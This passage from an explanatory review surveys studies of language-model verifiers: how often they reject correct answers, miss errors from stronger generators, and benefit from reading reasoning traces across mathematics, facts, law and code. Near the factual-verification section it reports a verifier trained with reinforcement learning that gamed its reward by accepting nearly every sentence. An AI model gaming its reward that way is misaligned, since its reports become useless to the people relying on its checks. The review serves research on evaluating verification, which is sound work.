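- **Knowledge.** 1,196 questions from MMLU-Pro, most with ten options.
- **Reasoning in ordinary language.** 901 multiple-choice questions on law-school-style passages, logic puzzles written in English, and graduate-level science.

The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and each served as both generator and verifier. Each generator answered every problem 64 times, and a problem's difficulty is the average share of right answers across all 15 models. Each verifier wrote an explanation and then a verdict.

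### Harder problems cause more false alarms

Verifiers in all three groups rejected correct answers more often as the problems got harder. Their error recall showed no clear trend, although one might expect wrong answers to be harder to spot on harder problems.

According to Zhou and colleagues, the false alarms arise because many verifiers solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On a hard problem, the verifier's own answer is often wrong, so it rejects a correct one.

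One example is the ball-swapping problem that misled Lightman and colleagues' process reward model. A small generator correctly answered 1/3. GPT-4o also found that two of the six balls would give matching bags, but then wrote that only one particular ball would work, calculated 1/5 and rejected the answer. Another example is a logic puzzle in which platypuses are mammals and the question is whether it follows that they are reptiles. The official answer is "uncertain", because nothing in the puzzle rules out an animal being both. The verifier judged the generator's reasoning mostly correct but rejected its answer of "uncertain" in favor of "no".

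Zhou and colleagues checked how common this is by having GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's explanations. In 39.1% of the cases where GPT-4o rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, it had made a mistake in its own solution. In some of the other cases, it may have fairly criticized a flawed argument for a correct answer.

### Solving the problem compared with inspecting the solution

A verifier can solve the problem and compare answers, or it can inspect the given solution for mistakes. Zhou and colleagues count a verifier as solving if its explanation reveals, even partly, what it thinks the answer should be. A verifier that only inspects might point out a missing step or a contradiction without working out the answer.

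A verifier that only solves and compares doesn't use the trace at all, so it is an answer-only verifier. Its performance is easy to calculate. Let p be the chance that it solves the problem. Let s be the chance that, when both it and the generator are wrong, they give the same wrong answer. It rejects a right answer whenever its own answer is wrong, and it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake:

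false-alarm rate = 1 − p

error recall = 1 − (1 − p)s

balanced accuracy = (1 + p − (1 − p)s) / 2

Suppose s is 0.2. If harder problems lower p from 0.9 to 0.5, the false-alarm rate rises from 0.10 to 0.50, but error recall falls only from 0.98 to 0.90. Two wrong answers rarely match when there are many possible answers, so even a verifier that often gets the problem wrong will reject most wrong answers. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that difficulty mainly affected false alarms.

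The formula also explains why some verifiers had a balanced accuracy below 0.5, worse than guessing, on the hardest questions in ordinary language. Zhou and colleagues trace this to questions with only three or four options. If a verifier always picks a wrong option on a three-option question, it rejects every right answer. It catches a wrong answer only when the generator picked the other wrong option, which happens half the time if the choices are random. (In their appendix, they write that the verifier catches the error when both pick the same wrong option, but it would accept a matching answer.) Balanced accuracy is then 0.25. Random guessing among the three options would give 0.5, so these verifiers must have picked particular wrong options more often than chance.

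Real verifiers mix solving and inspecting. Zhou and colleagues tried two other prompts with Qwen2.5-72B, one that made it solve the problem first and one that made it check the solution step by step. The effects of difficulty and generator strength were similar with both prompts.

### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch

Error recall was much lower when the generator was stronger. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern in all three groups of problems. False alarms fell only slightly as generators got stronger.

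Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall in error recall to the kinds of mistakes that generators make. They had GPT-4.1-mini examine 98,782 wrong responses for contradictions, basic errors in arithmetic or facts, and missing final answers. These errors became rarer as generators got stronger. In one solution, Llama-3.1-8B was calculating the probability that two randomly chosen primes have an even sum. It correctly stated that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted those cases as even and got a probability of 1. The verifier detected the contradiction. Strong generators more often miss a case early and reason consistently from there, so the solution contains no contradiction.

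Some of the fall in error recall could come from wrong labels. To compare generators fairly, Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every generator got wrong at least once. A problem whose official answer is wrong is likely to pass this filter, because correct answers to it are marked as errors. A verifier that accepted a strong generator's correct answer to such a problem would then appear to have missed an error. Strong generators make few real mistakes, so even a small number of wrong labels could noticeably lower the error recall on their answers.

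It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the reasoning rather than the answers. Strong models may make mistakes that the verifier would also make, which would raise s and lower error recall even with the trace hidden. Tu and colleagues' test is evidence that the reasoning contributes, because GPT-4o caught most of DeepSeek's wrong factual answers when the traces were hidden but not when it could see them.

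### Stronger verifiers help most on problems of medium difficulty

Overall, verifiers that solved more problems were also better at checking answers. On problems of medium difficulty, the correlation between the two abilities was above 0.9. On hard problems, stronger verifiers were only slightly better at checking than weaker ones. On easy problems, some verifiers that could solve almost all of them still differed by about 0.1 in balanced accuracy.

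Zhou and colleagues give approximate figures for a few verifiers on mathematics. The last column of the table shows how well each would do, by the formula above, if it only solved the problem itself and compared answers. The low end of each range is for a verifier whose wrong answers always match the generator's, and the high end is for one whose wrong answers never do.

| Share of models' answers that are right | Verifier | Problems it solves | Balanced accuracy, reading the solution | Balanced accuracy, solving and comparing |
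|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4–0.7 |
| 20–30% | Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6–0.8 |
| 40–50% | A weaker model | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5–0.75 |
| 40–50% | Qwen3-32B | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.8–0.9 |

In the last row, Qwen3-32B did worse when it read the solution than it should have done by ignoring it and solving the problem itself. The same must be true of at least one verifier on the easy problems, because two verifiers that solve nearly everything should both have a balanced accuracy close to 1 and so shouldn't differ by 0.1.

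These numbers are rough, and Zhou and colleagues didn't run the answer-only test. The gap could arise because verifiers reason less when checking than when solving. In one comparison, GPT-4o averaged 193 tokens to check an answer and 482 to solve the problem. Reading a plausible solution may also make the verifier less likely to work through the problem itself. In either case, a verifier that can usually solve the problem might do better if it wrote its own answer before seeing the generator's reasoning.

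For the weaker verifiers in the table, reading the solution may well have helped. Qwen2.5-72B reached 0.7 on problems that it solved correctly only 40% of the time, which is the highest score it could have reached just by comparing the solution's final answer with its own.

When Zhou and colleagues let Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B reason at length before giving a verdict, error recall improved as problems got easier, which hadn't happened with the ordinary verifiers. Errors from strong generators were still harder to catch.

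### What this means for choosing models

Sampling many answers and keeping only those the verifier accepts improves accuracy most when the generator is fairly weak. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty, with GPT-4o as the verifier. Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma2-9B before checking, but only 2.5 points more accurate among the answers GPT-4o accepted.

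With strong generators, verification raised accuracy by at most about 10 points, and GPT-4o was little better than Qwen2.5-7B as a verifier. Paying more for a verifier therefore gains little when errors are hardest to catch.

### Why a small set of answers hides bad reasoning

Inspecting the reasoning helps catch wrong answers only if unsound reasoning usually leads to them. How often this happens depends partly on how many answers are possible.

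Suppose 60% of a generator's traces are sound and always reach the right answer. The other 40% are unsound and end in a random guess among k options. The share of right answers that rest on unsound reasoning is then

(0.4 / k) / (0.6 + 0.4 / k).

Even a perfect detector of unsound reasoning would reject these right answers. The last column gives its balanced accuracy at detecting wrong answers.

| Possible answers | Right answers with unsound reasoning | Balanced accuracy of a perfect reasoning checker |
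|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 0.88 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.93 |
| 10 | 6% | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 1.00 |

The figure for two options is close to 26%, the lowest rate Wang and colleagues found when models chose the better of two responses. They add that developers who train models on mathematics often remove multiple-choice questions, which have few possible answers, or turn them into open ones. A comparison of two responses always has two outcomes, so this isn't possible there.

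However, Wang and colleagues counted a model's critique as flawed if its main points differed too much from those of a human critic. If a model preferred the better response for a good reason that the human didn't mention, its critique would count as flawed, so the reported rates of flawed critiques may be too high.

They chose this method because asking a model whether a critique was sound worked badly. On 49 critiques that they had labelled, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right verdict 73% of the time, GPT-5 mini 49% and GPT-4o mini 27%. When the same models instead compared the critique's main points with the human's, the figures rose to 92%, 86% and 73%. A reference for the reasoning itself apparently helped here, whereas a reference answer didn't help judges in the physics experiment find flawed reasoning behind right answers. However, 49 cases is a small sample.

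### Right answers from bad reasoning in mathematics

This problem can also occur in mathematics. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-32B before any reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward a model for right answers. The model often reached right answers on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams through inaccurate or incomplete reasoning.

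They found this while examining pass@K, the share of problems for which at least one of K attempts gives the right answer. With enough attempts, the untrained model caught up with a version trained with reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues then counted an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning were right. By this measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on both exams, even with 1,024 attempts.

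The number of attempts helps explain why this result differs from the one on MATH-500, where Wang and colleagues rarely found flawed reasoning behind right answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a single random guess is right one time in a thousand. But 1,024 random guesses would include at least one right answer 64% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴). A large set of possible answers protects much less against lucky guesses when someone takes many samples and looks for any that are right.

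The definition of bad reasoning also matters. Wen and colleagues required a trace to be complete as well as accurate, so a correct solution that skipped steps could fail. They had an 8-billion-parameter model check each trace several times, reported results under strict and lenient rules for combining its verdicts, and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. The trained model kept its lead under all the rules.

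Reinforcement learning that rewards only the answer can still improve the reasoning. If sound reasoning traces reach the right answer more often than unsound ones, they earn more reward on average, so training makes them more likely. Wen and colleagues prove this for a simplified version of a common training method. When they repeated the training, the share of right answers that had sound reasoning rose steadily. But sound and unsound traces earn the same reward when both reach the right answer. Late in training, when the model was getting most of the easy training questions right, a substantial fraction of those right answers still came with flawed reasoning.

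### Checking factual answers sentence by sentence

Factual answers are often partly right. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, trained verifiers to find the wrong sentences in answers to questions from a Chinese search engine. The verifiers saw the question, the answer and some supporting documents, but no reasoning trace from the generator, so they were all answer-only verifiers with extra evidence.

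An answer can seem to agree with the documents and still be false. For example, a document may say that George Orwell's *1984* came out in 1949, and a model asked when he wrote it may answer 1949, although he wrote it in 1948. Ma and colleagues therefore had human annotators label separately whether each sentence agreed with the documents and whether it was true.

They compared their own model with an outcome reward model and a process reward model, trained here on a label for each sentence. Their model first judges whether a sentence agrees with the documents, then writes a reason, and then judges whether the sentence is true.

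| Verifier | F1 on wrong sentences | Finds the worst of several answers |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 0.256 | 32.2% |
| Process reward model | 0.319 | 34.8% |
| Their model without the written reason | 0.324 | 34.8% |
| Their model | 0.338 | 36.4% |
| Their model after reinforcement learning | 0.345 | 36.9% |

None of these verifiers is good at finding wrong sentences. The annotators marked 86.86% of the answers as correct. If the same share of sentences is correct, a verifier that flagged every sentence would have an F1 of about 0.23, and the outcome reward model scores barely higher than that.

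The first column is also unfair to the outcome reward model, which gives every sentence in an answer the same score and so can't pick out the wrong one. The last column is a better comparison because it scores whole answers. Sentence labels added 2.6 points there, and the best version of the paper's model added another 2.1. Labels for individual steps or sentences seem to help with facts as well as mathematics, but the gain is small.

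Reinforcement learning helped only after Ma and colleagues changed the reward. When they rewarded the verifier only for correct verdicts, it got worse at finding wrong sentences, because most sentences are true and it could get a high reward by accepting nearly everything. They fixed this by adding a bonus for each wrong sentence it caught and a penalty for each one it missed.

A step in mathematics usually follows from the problem and the earlier steps, but a generator's reasoning can't establish when a novel was published unless it cites evidence that the verifier can check. For such factual questions, documents or search results may be more useful to a verifier than the generator's reasoning.

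### Legal reasoning

In law, the final answer may be a simple choice, such as whether to dismiss a case, while the reasoning has to cover many issues. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, built a test from 24,406 Korean court judgments. A generator reads the facts, predicts the court's order and explains its reasoning.

Each judgment becomes a tree of issues. In one case, a family sued an insurance company for payment after a death. The company had to pay only if the death was a sudden, fortuitous and external accident, and whether it was external depended on whether the person had choked or died from an existing illness. Two explanations could both predict that the court would dismiss the claim, even if only one of them considered these conditions.

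A language-model judge scores the explanation out of 10. An explanation earns 5 points for the right order, up to 2 for mentioning the issues, and up to 3 for reaching the court's conclusion on them. If there are four issues below the main claim, an explanation that gets the order right, mentions three issues and reaches the court's conclusion on two of them scores 5 + 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.75 = 8. GPT-4.1 had the highest average of the 12 generators, at 5.71.

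Lee and colleagues also had two groups of lawyers score 44 explanations. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Scorers compared | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Two groups of lawyers | 0.87 |
| Lawyers and GPT or Gemini models | 0.62–0.74 |
| Lawyers and Gemma-3-12B | 0.53 |
| Lawyers and Gemma-3-4B | 0.20 |

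Small models did poorly at judging whether an explanation had reached the court's conclusions, even when they were given those conclusions. Larger models did better but could be too lenient. Gemini 2.0 Flash often accepted a legal concept that was only related to the one in the judgment, but it rarely rejected one that matched.

Lee and colleagues found that the judges agreed with each other more when they assessed separate issues than when they received the full judgment and assigned one overall score.

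These scores don't measure how well a judge would do without the court's judgment, and the study has no answer-only arm. It does show that reading the reasoning can reveal how a generator failed, which the answer alone can't. Some generators reasoned badly about the facts, and others never identified an issue that the court considered. The second failure is an omission, a kind of flaw that Park and colleagues' verifier usually missed, but a judge with a list of the issues can check for it.

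### Code and agents

Code differs from the other tasks because the answer itself contains the steps that produce the result. A verifier that sees only the finished program can read every instruction and can also run it. If a program for bakery problems returns 60 where the known answer is 30, one test exposes the error without anyone reading the code. But tests cover only the inputs someone thought to try. The generator's reasoning could still help by showing, for instance, that the generator misunderstood what the program was for.

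Agents are the opposite case, since Mohammadi's judge couldn't detect faults that left the reply unchanged until it saw the steps.

### When a weaker reader can use a stronger model's trace

A verifier can benefit most from reading the reasoning when it can't solve the problem itself but can follow the steps. Roytburg and colleagues tested this with 84,396 traces from 12 open reasoning models on MATH, GPQA and logic questions from the LSAT, a law-school entrance exam.

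They first measured how useful each model's traces are to small models. They took traces that reached the right answer, showed a small model only the first part, and had it finish the problem. They repeated this at many points along the trace, and they call the small model's average accuracy transfer utility. If a small model solves the bakery problem 30% of the time after reading step 1, 70% after step 2 and 100% after step 3, the trace's transfer utility is about 0.67.

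A trace could score well just by stating the answer early. When Roytburg and colleagues cut each trace off where the answer first appeared, the ranking of the 12 models stayed similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.84. Longer traces tended to score higher, but length didn't fully explain the ranking either.

They then used small models as verifiers. Each read the question and a full trace, then answered "yes" or "no" to whether the reasoning was correct. Some incorrect traces occurred naturally, on problems that most of the models had failed. Others were correct traces that Gemini 2.5 Pro had altered by planting an error that changed the final answer.

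The verifiers always read the trace, but the earlier formula estimates how well they could do by solving the problems themselves and comparing answers. For the multiple-choice questions, the estimate assumes that wrong options are equally likely, with five options on the LSAT and four on GPQA. For MATH, it assumes that two wrong answers never match, so the estimate is an upper limit.

| Verifier and questions | Solves alone | Balanced accuracy, planted errors | Natural errors | Estimate, solving and comparing |
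|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, MATH | 0.21 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Phi-3-Mini, LSAT | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3-Mini, GPQA | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| OLMo-3-7B, MATH | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| OLMo-3-7B, LSAT | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| OLMo-3-7B, GPQA | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, LSAT | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
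| Llama-3.2-1B, GPQA | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

On mathematics and logic, Phi-3-Mini and OLMo-3-7B judged answers much better than they could have by solving the problems themselves. This is some of the best evidence that reading the reasoning can help a verifier. Phi-3-Mini has only 3.8 billion parameters and had to reply with one word, so it had no room to work out an answer.

The natural errors came from problems that most models failed, so a verifier could score well just by recognizing hard questions. The planted errors avoid this but may be easier to spot than natural ones. The scores for solving problems alone may also be too low, since OLMo-3-7B scores 0.21 on MATH, the same as a model about half its size. Still, Phi-3-Mini would have to solve about 59% of the MATH problems alone to reach 0.79 without the trace.

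The traces barely helped Llama-3.2-1B. On planted errors in mathematics, it did worse than guessing. A verifier evidently needs some minimum ability before it can benefit from the reasoning.

The results also depended on the generator. The table shows how many wrong MATH answers Phi-3-Mini caught from five of the generators. Accuracy is each generator's average over all three sets of questions.

| Generator | Accuracy | Transfer utility on MATH | Error recall, planted errors | Error recall, natural errors |
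|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.35 |

The most accurate generator made the natural errors that were hardest to catch, as in Zhou and colleagues' study. But accuracy doesn't fully explain how hard errors are to catch, since Phi-3-Mini caught nearly as many of DeepSeek-R1's errors as of QwQ-32B's, although DeepSeek-R1 is far more accurate. GPT-OSS-120B writes short traces with little repetition, which may leave out steps that a small model needs. Across the generators, transfer utility had a rank correlation of 0.81 with Phi-3-Mini's F1 on natural errors in MATH, or 0.58 after controlling for trace length. This doesn't prove that making traces more useful to small models would make the errors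 in them easier to catch.

Roytburg and colleagues scored reasoning traces with two reward models that rate the whole response and one process reward model. On problems that all 12 generators got right, no score had more than a negligible correlation with transfer utility. A developer who selects traces by these scores therefore won't necessarily get ones that a weaker verifier can check.

On GPQA's science questions, clear traces didn't help verifiers catch errors and may have made it harder. Phi-3-Mini caught 35% of GPT-OSS-20B's natural errors, but only 2.5% of DeepSeek-R1's and none of Kimi-K2-Thinking's, though the last two generators had the highest transfer utility. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that the small models lack the scientific knowledge to check the claims. A model can redo the arithmetic in a mathematics trace or test a logical step against the rules in the question, but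 it can't check a chemistry claim without knowing the relevant chemistry.
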